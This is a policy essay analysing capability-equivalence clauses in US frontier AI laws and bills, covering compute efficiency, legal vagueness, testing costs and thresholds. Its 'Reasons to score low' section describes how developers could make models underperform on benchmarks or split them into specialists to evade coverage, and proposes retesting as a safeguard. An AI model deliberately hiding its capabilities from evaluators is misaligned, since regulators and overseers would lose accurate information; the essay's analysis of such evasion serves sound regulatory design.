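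In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out that greater efficiency has two effects at once. An access effect lets more developers reach a given performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A performance effect lets everyone get more from the same budget, so the largest spenders move ahead again. They therefore usually encounter new abilities first, including dangerous ones, and others reach them later.

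The delay gives society time to prepare. If a leading developer spends $100 million on a model, a developer with $1 million can match that model after about three years if g is 3, and after 1.7 years if g is 10. In the meantime, the leader can test for the ability, warn the government and help to build defenses. It can also use its newer, stronger models to counter threats from weaker ones, for example by finding software flaws before attackers do.

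Where this works, it supports the critics. A model with the hacking skills of 2024 is much less of a threat to software that defenders have checked with 2027 models, so a clause that still covered that model would address a danger that has largely passed.

But the defense depends on three conditions. The leader has to notice the ability, and Pilz and his colleagues warn that some abilities become apparent only after a model is widely available. The leader also has to keep the model's parameters private, because releasing them gives everyone the ability at once. And a stronger model has to help the defender in that field. Pilz and his colleagues doubt that it does in biotechnology, where even a very capable protein-prediction model might not lead to a cure for a toxin designed with a somewhat weaker one. In such fields the supporters are right, and a model should not be exempted just because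 time has passed.

The clause's widening coverage is therefore useful for abilities that society can't learn to defend against, but a drawback for those it can. A clause based on general performance covers both kinds of ability because it applies to the whole model. This makes it more suitable for the first years after a new level of capability appears, when nobody knows which dangers will last, than for later years.

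The clause's widening coverage also makes it harder to enforce. A government can monitor a few companies with enormous data centers. But *The Closing Window* warns that as the compute needed for dangerous models falls, developers will be able to train them on small clusters that nobody monitors, and perhaps eventually on a single consumer graphics chip. The clause would still legally cover those models, but mostly law-abiding developers would comply.

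### Expiry dates, reviews and cost floors

**Expiry dates** are the simplest remedy. A legislature could decide the smallest developer it is willing to regulate and set the clause to expire before it covers smaller ones. To spare developers who spend $1 million or less on a model, the clause could last 2.8 years when g is 3 and 1.6 years when g is 10, according to the table above. A cautious legislature would have to choose the shorter period. An expiry date also forces legislators to review the evidence, but if they don't renew the clause, dangerous efficient models become exempt when it expires.

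A less abrupt option is a rolling date anchor, which could compare each model with one trained using 10^26 FLOP two years earlier. If efficiency improves by a constant factor g each year, the compute needed to match the reference would stay at 10^26 / g², or about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP if g is 3 and 10^24 if g is 10. The clause would still cover models from developers who are a couple of years ahead of the general trend in efficiency. But it would stop covering each old ability after two years, whether or not anyone had found a defense against it.

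Periodic review can take account of such differences. Heim and Koessler would have regulators consider better algorithms, the burden on small developers, whether the covered models have proved harmless, and how well society can defend itself. The same considerations could help regulators decide whether to move a date anchor. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to give CAISI this kind of task by having it write and regularly update a definition based on dangerous capabilities.

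The difficulty is that review can be slow. The US Food and Drug Administration takes three and a half years on average to make a new rule. In that time, the compute needed to match the reference would fall 47-fold if g is 3, and about 3,000-fold if g is 10. Review therefore works only if the law sets a deadline and specifies what happens when the regulator misses it.

**Cost floors** protect small developers most directly. The $100 million floor in SB 1047 was far too high to combine with an equivalence clause, but a lower one could work for a while. At current prices, the main training run would cost about $3 million for DeepSeek's V4-Pro and at most $1.4 million for V4.1-Flash. A $5 million floor would exempt both and defeat the clause's purpose. A $1 million floor would cover V4-Pro, and probably V4.1-Flash, while exempting most university projects.

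On the figures above, an average developer will be able to match the reference model for less than $1 million 1.6 to 2.8 years after 2024. The floor would then exempt the efficient models that the clause was written to cover. Lowering the floor each year would restore that coverage, but it would also bring small developers back under the clause.

An exemption based on evidence, like the one in SB 1047's spring text, avoids this trade-off better than one based on a date or a sum of money, because it releases small developers only once someone has shown that a stronger model lacks hazardous capabilities. It works only if someone publishes the test results and the tests cover those capabilities directly, since a model that is weaker on general benchmarks may still be better at one dangerous task.

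## Whether developers can know that the clause applies to them

A developer might not be able to tell whether an equivalence clause covers its model. Critics treat this as a legal defect, separate from the question of whether more coverage is a good idea. Their argument, parts of which the California Chamber of Commerce's coalition used against SB 1047 in 2024, has four steps:

1. People must be able to tell in advance whether a legal duty binds them.
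2. A developer can count training operations beforehand, but can't know how well a model performs until it has trained and tested it.
3. "Similar performance" has no agreed test and no agreed margin.
4. An equivalence clause therefore gives developers too little notice.

### How much notice the law requires

In the United States, the requirement comes from the Constitution's guarantee of due process. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Johnson v. United States* (2015), a criminal law is invalid if it is too vague to give ordinary people fair notice of what it punishes, or so lacking in standards that it invites arbitrary enforcement.

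Courts are more lenient about business regulation. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. The Flipside, Hoffman Estates, Inc.* (1982), a shop that sold pipes and clips alongside records challenged an Illinois village's rule requiring a license to sell items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the shop, reasoning that businesses plan carefully, can be expected to read the relevant laws, and can often ask the authorities what a rule means. Rice's *Reforming Variable Vagueness* explains that courts are strictest with criminal laws and laws that threaten constitutional rights, and less strict with civil laws, economic regulations and laws that require proof of a guilty state of mind. SB 1047 was an economic regulation with mainly civil penalties, so courts would probably have applied the more lenient standard.

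The EU principle of legal certainty requires rules to be clear and precise, so that people can "ascertain unequivocally what their rights and obligations are". The Court of Justice repeated that formula in a 2017 judgment about the Russian oil company Rosneft. Rosneft complained that EU sanctions on oil projects used unclear terms, such as "waters deeper than 150 metres", without specifying where to measure from, and "shale", on which it said even geologists disagree. The court upheld the rules, although breaking them could be a crime. It accepted that general wording may leave borderline cases in doubt, as long as a rule is clear in the large majority of cases, and that companies may need legal advice.

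So neither legal system guarantees certainty in advance. Both require a reasonable chance of finding out.

The EU's Digital Services Act is a more recent case and comes closer to the problem of an undefined measurement. It puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million active users a month. The European Commission could have specified how to count them but had not, and Euronews (2025) reported that companies' figures could therefore differ. Zalando, an online fashion retailer, complained that some platforms had counted visitors and others logged-in customers. The Commission had designated Zalando for these duties on the basis of 83 million users. The law covers only the part of Zalando's site where outside sellers offer their goods, and Zalando replied that only about 30 million people counted as users of that part, based on an estimate from sales.

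Zalando lost its challenge to its platform designation in September 2025, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation* (2025). It couldn't show which users had seen outside sellers' offers, so the Commission could count all users. The law firm A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* (2025) explains that the lack of an official counting method did not breach legal certainty, and that a company had to choose its own reliable method that didn't underestimate the number of users. Zalando has appealed, arguing among other things that the judges reversed the burden of proof and undermined legal certainty, as MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026) reports.

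If the ruling stands, a provider would be unlikely to defeat a designation under the AI Act merely by arguing that the Commission has published no official test of high-impact capabilities. But the ruling also made the company bear the consequences of the uncertainty. A court that applied the same logic to an equivalence clause might treat a start-up's model as equal to the reference model because the start-up couldn't prove it was weaker.

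In a 1996 judgment published by BAILII, the European Court of Justice ruled on a customs regulation that referred to a heading in an old tariff list. A new list with significantly different headings had replaced the old one, but the Commission had not amended the regulation. The court held that customs officials could not apply the regulation to imports made after the change, because traders could no longer determine its scope. An equivalence clause could fail in the same way if it referred to a model that its developer later withdrew. Drafters can prevent this by writing the reference model's scores into the law.

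### The imaginary model in court

*Johnson* is a more serious threat to a clause like SB 1047's, because the U.S. Supreme Court objected to two uncertainties that the clause shared. The case concerned a federal law that lengthened prison sentences for people with earlier convictions for violent felonies, including any crime with a "serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to assess the risk of an imagined "ordinary case" of the crime instead of what the defendant had done. They had no way to decide, for example, whether the ordinary burglar enters an occupied home at night or an empty one by day. The law also left unclear how much risk made a crime a violent felony. The Court held that these two uncertainties together made that wording unconstitutionally vague.

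SB 1047's clause required a court to imagine a model trained in 2024, including its data and post-training, and then decide how close counted as "similar". A court might have found the clause too vague even though some cases, such as DeepSeek's V4-Pro, were easy. In *Johnson*, the justices rejected the argument that easy cases save a vague law. They cited an earlier decision that struck down a law against "unjust or unreasonable" grocery prices, even though $1,000 for a pound of sugar would plainly be unreasonable. The 1982 decision, by contrast, required a business to show that a regulation was vague in all its applications. It is uncertain which approach a court would take to an AI law.

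There are good reasons to think the clause would have survived. *Johnson* involved a prison sentence of at least 15 years, and the Supreme Court had tried for nine years to find a workable reading of the law. The Court also said it did not doubt that laws applying a standard like "substantial risk" to real conduct are constitutional. SB 1047 applied its standard to the developer's real model, although it compared that model with an imaginary one. Still, the imaginary comparison was the clause's weakest point both legally and technically, and using a real reference model removes that weakness.

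### What a developer can know before training

Heim and Koessler argue that a law's first filter should use something a developer can measure early, which rules out capability tests. Hobbhahn and colleagues call the prediction of abilities from scaling laws "still elusive". But a developer only has to know whether its model will reach the clause's performance threshold, not exactly what it will score, and companies that spend millions on a training run usually forecast the result first.

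Suppose the clause's performance threshold is 63.8%, GPT-4o's plain average on the four benchmarks in the Joint Research Centre study. If a developer forecasts 57% for its next model, the 6.8-point gap suggests that the clause won't apply, because Krajewski and his colleagues' predictions were off by only about 2 points on average. If the forecast is 62%, the gap is within that error, and the developer should prepare for the clause to apply. The forecast is less useful if the error is closer to the 5.6 points they found on school mathematics, or if the developer has changed its training method.

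Forecasting also costs money. If each test run used three times as much compute as the one before, and the planned model used 6.7 times as much as the largest test run, the test runs would together add about 22% to the compute bill. Large developers make such runs anyway to choose a design, but a start-up with a budget for only one model might not.

A developer can learn more during the training run by testing saved copies of the unfinished model. These tests can help it decide when to start protecting the model against theft, since a half-trained model that performs badly isn't worth much to a thief. The precautions could start when a copy scores within, say, ten points of the level at which the clause applies. But a company can't build strong security in a week, and post-training can raise scores sharply after the main run ends.

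The objection about timing is therefore stronger for some duties than for others. A developer can test a finished model before it has to publish a safety report or release the model. Duties that begin before training require the developer to forecast the model's performance, and a few models will perform better than anyone forecast. SB 1047's phrase "could reasonably be expected" would have excused the developers of those models.

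### A published line and a safe harbor

Drafters can cure the vagueness of "similar performance" more easily than any of the other problems. A redrafted clause might have these parts:

- The law covers any model that averages at least 63.8% on four named tests.
- An annex gives the version of each test, the instructions and the number of runs.
- If a model finishes within two points of the line, the regulator repeats the tests, and its result counts.
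- A developer that follows the instructions and finishes at least five points below the line has a safe harbor. The state can't fine it for its earlier conduct, even if a later test goes the other way, unless it cheated.

The five-point margin is generous. If each of the four scores has an independent error of 2.5 points, their average has an error of only about 1.25 points. The 63.8% figure is only an example.

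A safe harbor based on compute would spare very few developers from testing. By the estimates in the previous section, an average developer might match the 2024 reference in 2027 with between 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP. A cautious legislature would have to set the safe harbor at the bottom of that range. If prices keep falling at the latest rate, 10^22 FLOP will cost about $2,000 in 2027, so the safe harbor would protect students and hobbyists but hardly any companies. Most start-ups would have to rely on their test scores to know whether the clause applies to them.

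### Self-assessment or designation

A legislature can make developers apply the test themselves, as SB 1047 would have done, or let a regulator decide model by model, as the EU does below its compute threshold.

| | Self-assessment | Designation |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | the developer applies the test and may get it wrong | the regulator tells the developer |
| Start of duties | as soon as the model meets the test, or earlier if the developer should expect it to | when the decision arrives, usually after release |
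| Who pays for the tests | every developer near the line | mainly the regulator |
| Effect of a mistake | a fine, or needless precautions | a capable model stays exempt |

Designation almost completely resolves the complaint about notice, since the provider's duties begin only once it is notified. It does less to prevent arbitrary enforcement, because a regulator applying a vague standard can designate one company's model and ignore a rival's equally capable one. Zalando made a similar complaint about unequal treatment, and lost on that too.

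The larger drawback is delay. One person could finish all six benchmarks that Hobbhahn and his colleagues recommend in about 18 working days, whereas a regulator has to notice the model, gather evidence and hear the provider's response. Lawsuits take even longer. The Commission designated Zalando in April 2023, and the first judgment came more than two years later. Such a delay matters more for an AI model than for an online shop, because the model will be obsolete by then.

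It would work better to combine the two approaches, with developers assessing their own models and anyone near the line able to ask the regulator for a binding answer. The law should set a deadline for that answer and protect the developer until it arrives. It should also require a plain yes or no, because an official who has nothing to lose by being cautious may well give an AI company overly broad advice. When the owner of the shop in the 1982 case asked which goods needed a license, the village attorney advised him to remove everything in one section of the store "for his protection".

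### The cost of checking

The Joint Research Centre proposal limits each benchmark to $1,000 and three working days, which gives a rough guide to the cost of finding out whether a model is covered. The table treats these limits as costs and assumes that a day of skilled work costs $1,000.

| Where testing ends | Benchmarks | Computation | Working days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first step | 1 | $1,000 | 3 | $4,000 |
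| After the second step | 3 | $3,000 | 9 | $12,000 |
| After all the tests | 6 | $6,000 | 18 | $24,000 |

If the $1,000 covers only one run, the repeat runs that the proposal requires for three of the benchmarks add $6,000 to the cost of the full set. But Hobbhahn and colleagues point out that most developers run MMLU-Pro anyway, and that free software already exists for most of the tests. A developer's second model should also cost much less to check than its first.

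The $24,000 cost of full testing is a bearable 2.4% of the computation budget for a start-up that spends $1 million on a model, but a burdensome 24% for a university group that spends $100,000. Testing in stages lowers the total cost because most small models would need only the first step. If 100 developers test their models, and 80 stop after the first step, 10 after the second and 10 after the last, they spend $680,000 in total instead of $2.4 million.

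These figures assume that the law names a real model and gives its scores. Under SB 1047's wording, a developer could have tested its own model just as cheaply, but it would also have needed experts to estimate the imaginary model's scores and lawyers to judge whether the result was "similar". For a small company, their fees could easily have exceeded the cost of the tests.

Complying with the duties that follow costs much more than testing. A single full-time security specialist at the same daily rate costs about $250,000 a year, more than ten times as much as the full set of tests. When small developers say that an equivalence clause would ruin them, the relevant cost is that of the duties. That cost is a reason to lighten the duties or exempt harmless models, but not to leave models untested or developers unsure whether the clause applies to them.

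An unclear clause also burdens developers it doesn't cover. The 1982 judgment quotes an older observation that people faced with unclear laws "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" than they need to. A start-up that can't tell whether the clause applies to it might pay for precautions the law doesn't require, or train a weaker model than the law allows.

### Reasons to score low

An equivalence clause gives developers a reason to make their models look less capable, much as a compute threshold gives them a reason to use less compute. They could hide a model's capabilities in several ways.

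Under a clause like SB 1047's, a company's published benchmark scores could become evidence that its model was covered. Its lawyers would advise it to publish fewer scores, which would make models harder for customers and researchers to compare. A law can limit this effect by requiring developers of models near the threshold to report their results confidentially to the regulator, whatever they publish.

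A developer might tune a model to score below the clause's threshold. If this really weakens the model, the law harms only the product. A model that fails the tests but keeps its abilities is more worrying. For example, a developer could train a model to give wrong answers to questions in the style of one benchmark, then sell it to customers who never ask such questions. The clause should therefore count what a model can do after a modest effort to bring out its abilities, including some light retraining, and not just its first answers.

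A company could stay outside the clause by splitting general ability into narrow models. Suppose it trains four specialists, for general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. Each scores 90% on its own benchmark and 40% on the other three, so each averages 52.5%, well below the 63.8% line. A small program then sends each question to the right specialist, and the combined product scores 90% on all four benchmarks. If models are tested one at a time, the clause covers none of them. The remedy is to test the combination that customers use, or to treat models designed to work together as one. Splitting also takes more work, since the company has to train and maintain four models, but they could all start from the same base.

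Hobbhahn and his colleagues reply that customers reward high scores. This is convincing for a company whose model is far above the line, because it would have to give up a lot of performance to fall below it. It is much less convincing for a company whose model is two points above, since few customers would notice the difference and the company could save $250,000 a year on security alone. Start-ups feel both pressures most strongly, because the duties are large compared with their budgets but they also need good results to attract investors.

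Retesting by the regulator is the stronger safeguard, and it is also cheap. Once the regulator has set up the six benchmarks, running them costs at most about $6,000 a model, if the guide price includes repeat runs. A budget of $1 million would therefore pay for the computation to test more than 150 models.

SB 1047's spring text limited the fine for a first violation to 10% of the model's cost, or $100,000 for a model that cost $1 million. That is less than half of one security specialist's yearly pay, so a small developer that considered only the fine would have saved money by breaking the law.

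### Objections that better drafting can't answer

SB 1047's wording plausibly gave developers too little notice, because it compared their models with a hypothetical one and left the margin undefined, and each problem made the other worse. The same conclusion doesn't hold for equivalence clauses in general. If a clause names a reference model with published scores, specifies fixed tests and includes a safe harbor, a developer with a finished model can find out in a few weeks whether the clause applies.

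Unexpected capability is a harder problem. However the clause is worded, a developer can't know before training that its model will turn out far better than any reasonable forecast. A clause that punishes such a developer for not taking precautions during the run is therefore unworkable, but a clause can still give the developer a fixed period to comply after the first test results. For an open model, that period has to end before release.

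The other problem is that the regulator can't retest a model it doesn't know exists, such as one a company keeps for its own use. If the model is efficient, its training run may also be too small to attract attention. The developer would then have clear notice of its duties, but the regulator would depend on the developer's honesty or on a whistleblower.

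## What later US laws and bills put in its place

California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier models, but none contains an equivalence clause. Neither do the two bipartisan proposals that members of the US House of Representatives published in 2026. The closest wording was a rule on distilled models in New York's RAISE Act, which the state repealed in March 2026. The state laws do use the word "equivalent", but only to describe federal reporting rules that a developer may follow instead of the state's own.

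| Law or proposal | What makes a model a frontier model | Which developers have the strictest duties |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | above 10^26 operations and $100 million, or distilled from such a model for more than $5 million | those that have spent over $100 million on training frontier models |
| SB 53 (California, September 2025) | above 10^26 operations | annual revenue above $500 million |
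| RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | above 10^26 operations | annual revenue above $500 million |
| SB 315 (Illinois, July 2026) | above 10^26 operations | annual revenue above $500 million |
| Great American AI Act (House draft, June 2026) | above 10^26 operations | annual revenue above $500 million |
| FRONTIER Act (House bill, July 2026) | above 10^26 operations | over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI |

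### One definition in three states

*California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53) became law on September 29, 2025, a year to the day after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A model that took 7 × 10^25 operations in its main run and 4 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning is above the threshold. The definition doesn't mention the compute used to generate synthetic data, which the EU counts.

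Under the law, anyone who trains a frontier model must publish a short report when releasing it, report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and not mislead people about catastrophic risks. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing those risks, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

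Legislators knowingly left out smaller models. They wrote in their findings that the law should avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier", but acknowledged that these companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the original article with one that uses California's definitions. Hochul signed it on March 27, 2026, and the law takes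 effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The amendments removed the distillation rule, but they widened the law in one respect by removing the $100 million cost floor. If computation has kept getting cheaper at the latest rate, 10^26 operations now cost about $32 million. A start-up could therefore have used three times that many operations and stayed under the old floor, whereas the new text makes it a frontier developer with the lighter duties.

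Illinois followed with its own law on July 6, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the law uses the same compute and revenue figures. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify its main addition as a yearly independent third-party audit of large developers. The audit adds a requirement to the strictest tier but does not extend the law to more models.

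### A rule about a model's origin

New York's distillation rule was the only one of these definitions to refer to capabilities. It covered a smaller model trained on a larger one's outputs if the two had "similar or equivalent capabilities". The bill as introduced in March 2025 had no minimum cost for these models. The version that passed, the New York State Senate's *RAISE act* (2025), covered them only if the final training run cost more than $5 million.

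Suppose a company spends $150 million at current prices on training a teacher model, which buys about 4.8 × 10^26 operations. It then spends $8 million on a student model that performs about as well. The rule covers the student, although training it took only 2.5 × 10^25 operations. Pistillo and Villalobos were worried about companies doing this without ever releasing the teacher.

The rule had several gaps even for distilled models:

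- At current prices, $5 million buys about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, so an efficient student could stay under the floor.
- The teacher had to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million, so a student of a smaller teacher didn't count.
- For the same reason, a student of a student didn't count, unless the first student was itself above both thresholds.
- The duties applied only to "large developers", which had spent more than $100 million on training frontier models. A start-up that spent $8 million distilling another company's model would have had a frontier model but no duties.

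In practice, the rule covered student models that a large developer had made from its own models or a rival's, but it could not have covered a small model trained on ordinary data. It also left "similar or equivalent" undefined, as SB 1047 had done with "similar". This phrase may have been part of the problem, but that is only a guess, because Hochul's complaint concerned the bill as a whole.

### Tests of the developer's size

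A revenue test is meant to show whether a company can afford the duties. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of the bill's July 2025 text, proposed adding $100 million in annual revenue to the definition of a "large developer", to avoid overburdening start-ups. The transparency duties then applied only to large developers, so companies below that figure would have been exempt from them. The final law raised the figure to $500 million but kept some duties for smaller companies.

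The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a US House discussion draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would have brought back a full exemption. It would not have counted a company with revenue of $50 million or less as a frontier developer. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no product to sell yet could therefore have trained the world's largest model without any duties under the draft.

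Their formal bill in July, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), closes that gap at the lowest tier, which has no revenue test. The higher tiers add a test of AI spending. A developer counts as "large" if it has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous 36 months, and as "very large" if it meets the amounts in the table above. Only very large developers must have a licensed outside organization assess whether their safeguards are adequate.

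Spending is a better sign than revenue that a company is trying to build the most advanced models. But spending, like training compute, falls when a developer finds cheaper training methods, while revenue does not.

Neither test can bring additional models under the law, because both apply only to companies that have trained, or started training, a model above 10^26 operations. A company with $10 billion in revenue has no duties under the law if all its models stay below that threshold.

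This difficulty already arises in practice. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP each. Anthropic is probably still a frontier developer, since Epoch AI's rough estimate puts an earlier Claude model above the threshold. But SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover only its frontier models. If McCandlish is right, the law doesn't require Anthropic to apply its framework to most of the models it released in 2026, including some that were the best available.

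### Reviews that can only recommend or only raise

Each of the state laws provides for a regular review, and the FRONTIER Act would too.

| | Reviewer | First review | What the reviewer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Department of Technology | by January 1, 2027 | recommend new definitions |
| Amended RAISE Act | an office in the Department of Financial Services | 2028 | recommend changes to the law |
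| SB 315 | Illinois Emergency Management Agency | by January 1, 2029 | recommend changes to the law |
| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | within two years | raise the thresholds |

(The Illinois date comes from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the text as it left the first chamber.)

The July 2025 text of California's SB 53 would have let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation starting in 2027, but not to add developers that were poorly resourced or well behind the frontier. If such developers seemed to pose a substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General would have had to promptly propose a remedy to the Legislature. The final law drops both the power and this duty, leaving the yearly recommendations.

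Those recommendations are unlikely to favor an equivalence clause. SB 53 directs the department to prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let developers know before training whether they are covered. A count of operations is simpler than a performance test, easier for developers to estimate before training, and usually easier for outsiders to verify. The department must also aim for a definition that covers models "at the frontier", and a model that matches the best of 2024 is no longer at the frontier. The department could still recommend a performance test, because it must also reflect technological developments, but the Legislature would have to pass the change.

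New York's office has broader powers to make rules, but it probably can't use them to change the threshold. An agency can generally clarify a statute's definition but not override it, as *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains, and the 10^26 figure needs no clarification.

The FRONTIER Act is the only one of the four that lets an official change the compute threshold, and the official can only raise it. The bill requires the Under Secretary to set the threshold so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, and to take algorithmic efficiency into account. As Heim and Koessler pointed out, better algorithms can be a reason to lower a threshold as well as to raise it. If the Under Secretary found in 2028 that models trained with 10^25 operations could help someone make a biological weapon, the bill would require a published explanation of whether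 an increase was warranted but would provide no way to extend coverage to those models.

An earlier federal bill also set its threshold at 10^26 operations. It allowed changes in both directions but made them slow. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, which would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

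### A lower number and a list of traits

In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft reportedly treats models above 10^25 operations as frontier models, a tenth of the threshold in the other American texts. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected on X that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He thought some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies.

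Sacks is right that falling prices will bring smaller developers under a threshold of 10^25 operations. That much compute costs about $3 million at current prices, and will cost about $640,000 by 2030 if prices keep falling at the same rate. But any fixed threshold has this problem, and at that rate one of 10^26 would reach the same developers about six years later. His preferred remedy, a company-size test, would protect start-ups at either threshold. It would work better with the lower one, because it would then apply to large companies' efficient models.

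Most of the criticism of the draft was about other provisions. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model, and that outside evaluators would not need a license. Anthropic promised to rewrite the passage on overriding state laws, but that promise doesn't concern the compute threshold.

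Of the substitutes here, only a lower compute threshold would immediately cover more independently trained models. It would probably cover DeepSeek's V4-Pro, but it would also cover any mediocre model above the threshold. It would still miss any excellent model below it, such as V4.1-Flash.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits listed in the bill. This list is closer to the dangerous abilities in the 2023 executive order than to an equivalence clause. It could cover an efficient model, but only one with a listed trait. The bill is also far stricter, because it would ban these systems instead of requiring tests and precautions. Reason magazine objected in November that the bill would criminalize AI that people already use.

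### One efficient model under every test

Suppose a company with 20 employees and $5 million in revenue trains a model from scratch with 5 × 10^24 operations. The computation costs about $1.6 million at current prices. The model performs as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This is plausible because V4.1-Flash, from a larger company, used less compute and probably performs better.

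| Law or proposal | Covered? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, spring 2024 text | yes | it matches the reference model |
| RAISE Act, 2025 text | no | too little compute, and no teacher |
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act, SB 315 | no | a twentieth of the threshold |
| Great American AI Act draft | no | a twentieth of the threshold, and too little revenue |
| FRONTIER Act | no | a twentieth of the threshold, which no official can lower |
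| Anthropic's draft | no | half the reported threshold |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | perhaps | only if it has a listed trait |

The substitutes would help little even if the facts were different. If the company had distilled the model from a frontier model, New York's 2025 text would still have left it out, because its $1.6 million training cost is below the $5 million floor and the company was not a large developer. Having $1 billion in revenue would not change the result, since the company still wouldn't have trained a frontier model. A California state reviewer who noticed the model could only write to the Legislature. To cover the model by compute alone, a law would need a threshold below 5 × 10^24 operations. A threshold of 10^24 would cover it, along with any other general-purpose model that cost more than about $320,000 to train.

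The exemption would matter most after something had gone wrong. SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" as an event involving a frontier model, so if a thief stole this model's parameters and people died as a result, the company would have no duty under SB 53 to tell the state. The law encourages reports about smaller models, but only from companies that also have a frontier model. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the release of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but that power wouldn't cover this model.

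### The case for a plain number

Supporters of the present definitions can point out that a count of operations is simple and known in advance. Hochul's memorandum shows how much this matters to the officials who have to sign these laws. A clause with fixed tests and a safe harbor, like the one sketched in the previous section, would address much of her concern, but it would still be longer and harder to explain than the present definitions.

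Agreement between states is also valuable because a company that operates in California, New York and Illinois can now classify a model once. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* predicts that the New York amendments will ease compliance for developers working in several states. Agreement also helps states politically, because they can better answer the complaint that they have created a patchwork. The Springfield Business Journal describes the Illinois law as part of a state-led push for a national framework. If one state added an equivalence clause with its own benchmarks, it would weaken the states' answer to that complaint.

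This is a reason for states to act together, though, not a reason against equivalence. New York and Illinois copied California's definitions almost word for word, and they could copy a clause with named tests just as easily. Agreement also makes a threshold harder to update, because once three states share a number, each has a reason to wait for the others before changing it, even if all three know it is out of date.

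Legislators most often argue that the law should concentrate on the largest developers. FRONTIER Act co-sponsor Scott Franklin says in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that the bill focuses on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models". Those companies usually encounter new dangers first, for the reasons Pilz and his colleagues gave, so regulating them can give everyone else some warning. A small state office can also supervise five companies better than 500.

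That is a good argument for exempting the company with 20 employees, but a poor one for exempting an equally capable model from a company with $10 billion in revenue, which the present definitions also do. A legislature that wanted to concentrate on the largest developers could drop the compute test for them and cover all their general-purpose models above a modest level of capability. The revenue test would then protect start-ups.

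Defenders of these laws might argue that the stakes are lower than with SB 1047 because the laws mainly require transparency. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research group, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. But a threshold set at a fixed number of operations can also become outdated as the technology changes. And lighter duties make an equivalence clause easier to justify, because wider coverage then burdens small developers less.

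The duties could be as light as those in SB 53's lower tier. A small frontier developer's report needs to include only the company's website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output it supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on use. The company must also report serious incidents and avoid misleading claims about catastrophic risk. If an equivalence clause added models only to this tier, the company with 20 employees could comply in a few days, not counting the work of finding out whether its model matched the reference. The state would learn that the model existed and hear about serious incidents, but it would not get any safety test results, because SB 53 requires risk assessments only from large developers.

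### Proposals to bring capability back

The most direct proposal comes from the Center for Data Innovation, which wants CAISI to maintain a definition based on dangerous capabilities and to consult industry on it. The Center finds no strong technical basis for the thresholds in current laws. A single federal definition would also keep the states' definitions from diverging.

Unlike an equivalence clause, this would cover the 20-person company's model only if the model had a dangerous ability, which is closer to what legislators care about. But it would bring back the problem of deciding which developers have to run the tests, since nobody knows what an untested model can do. An equivalence clause could help by using general benchmarks to select which models take the more expensive tests for dangerous abilities.

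Congress could set this up and keep the certainty of a numerical threshold. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes an arrangement in which a statute sets a basic threshold and an agency issues a more detailed definition that it can update. The FRONTIER Act already creates an Under Secretary who could issue that definition. If the bill let the Under Secretary lower the compute threshold as well as raise it, and add a performance test by regulation, it could cover efficient models when evidence of danger appeared. Congress would have to grant these powers expressly.

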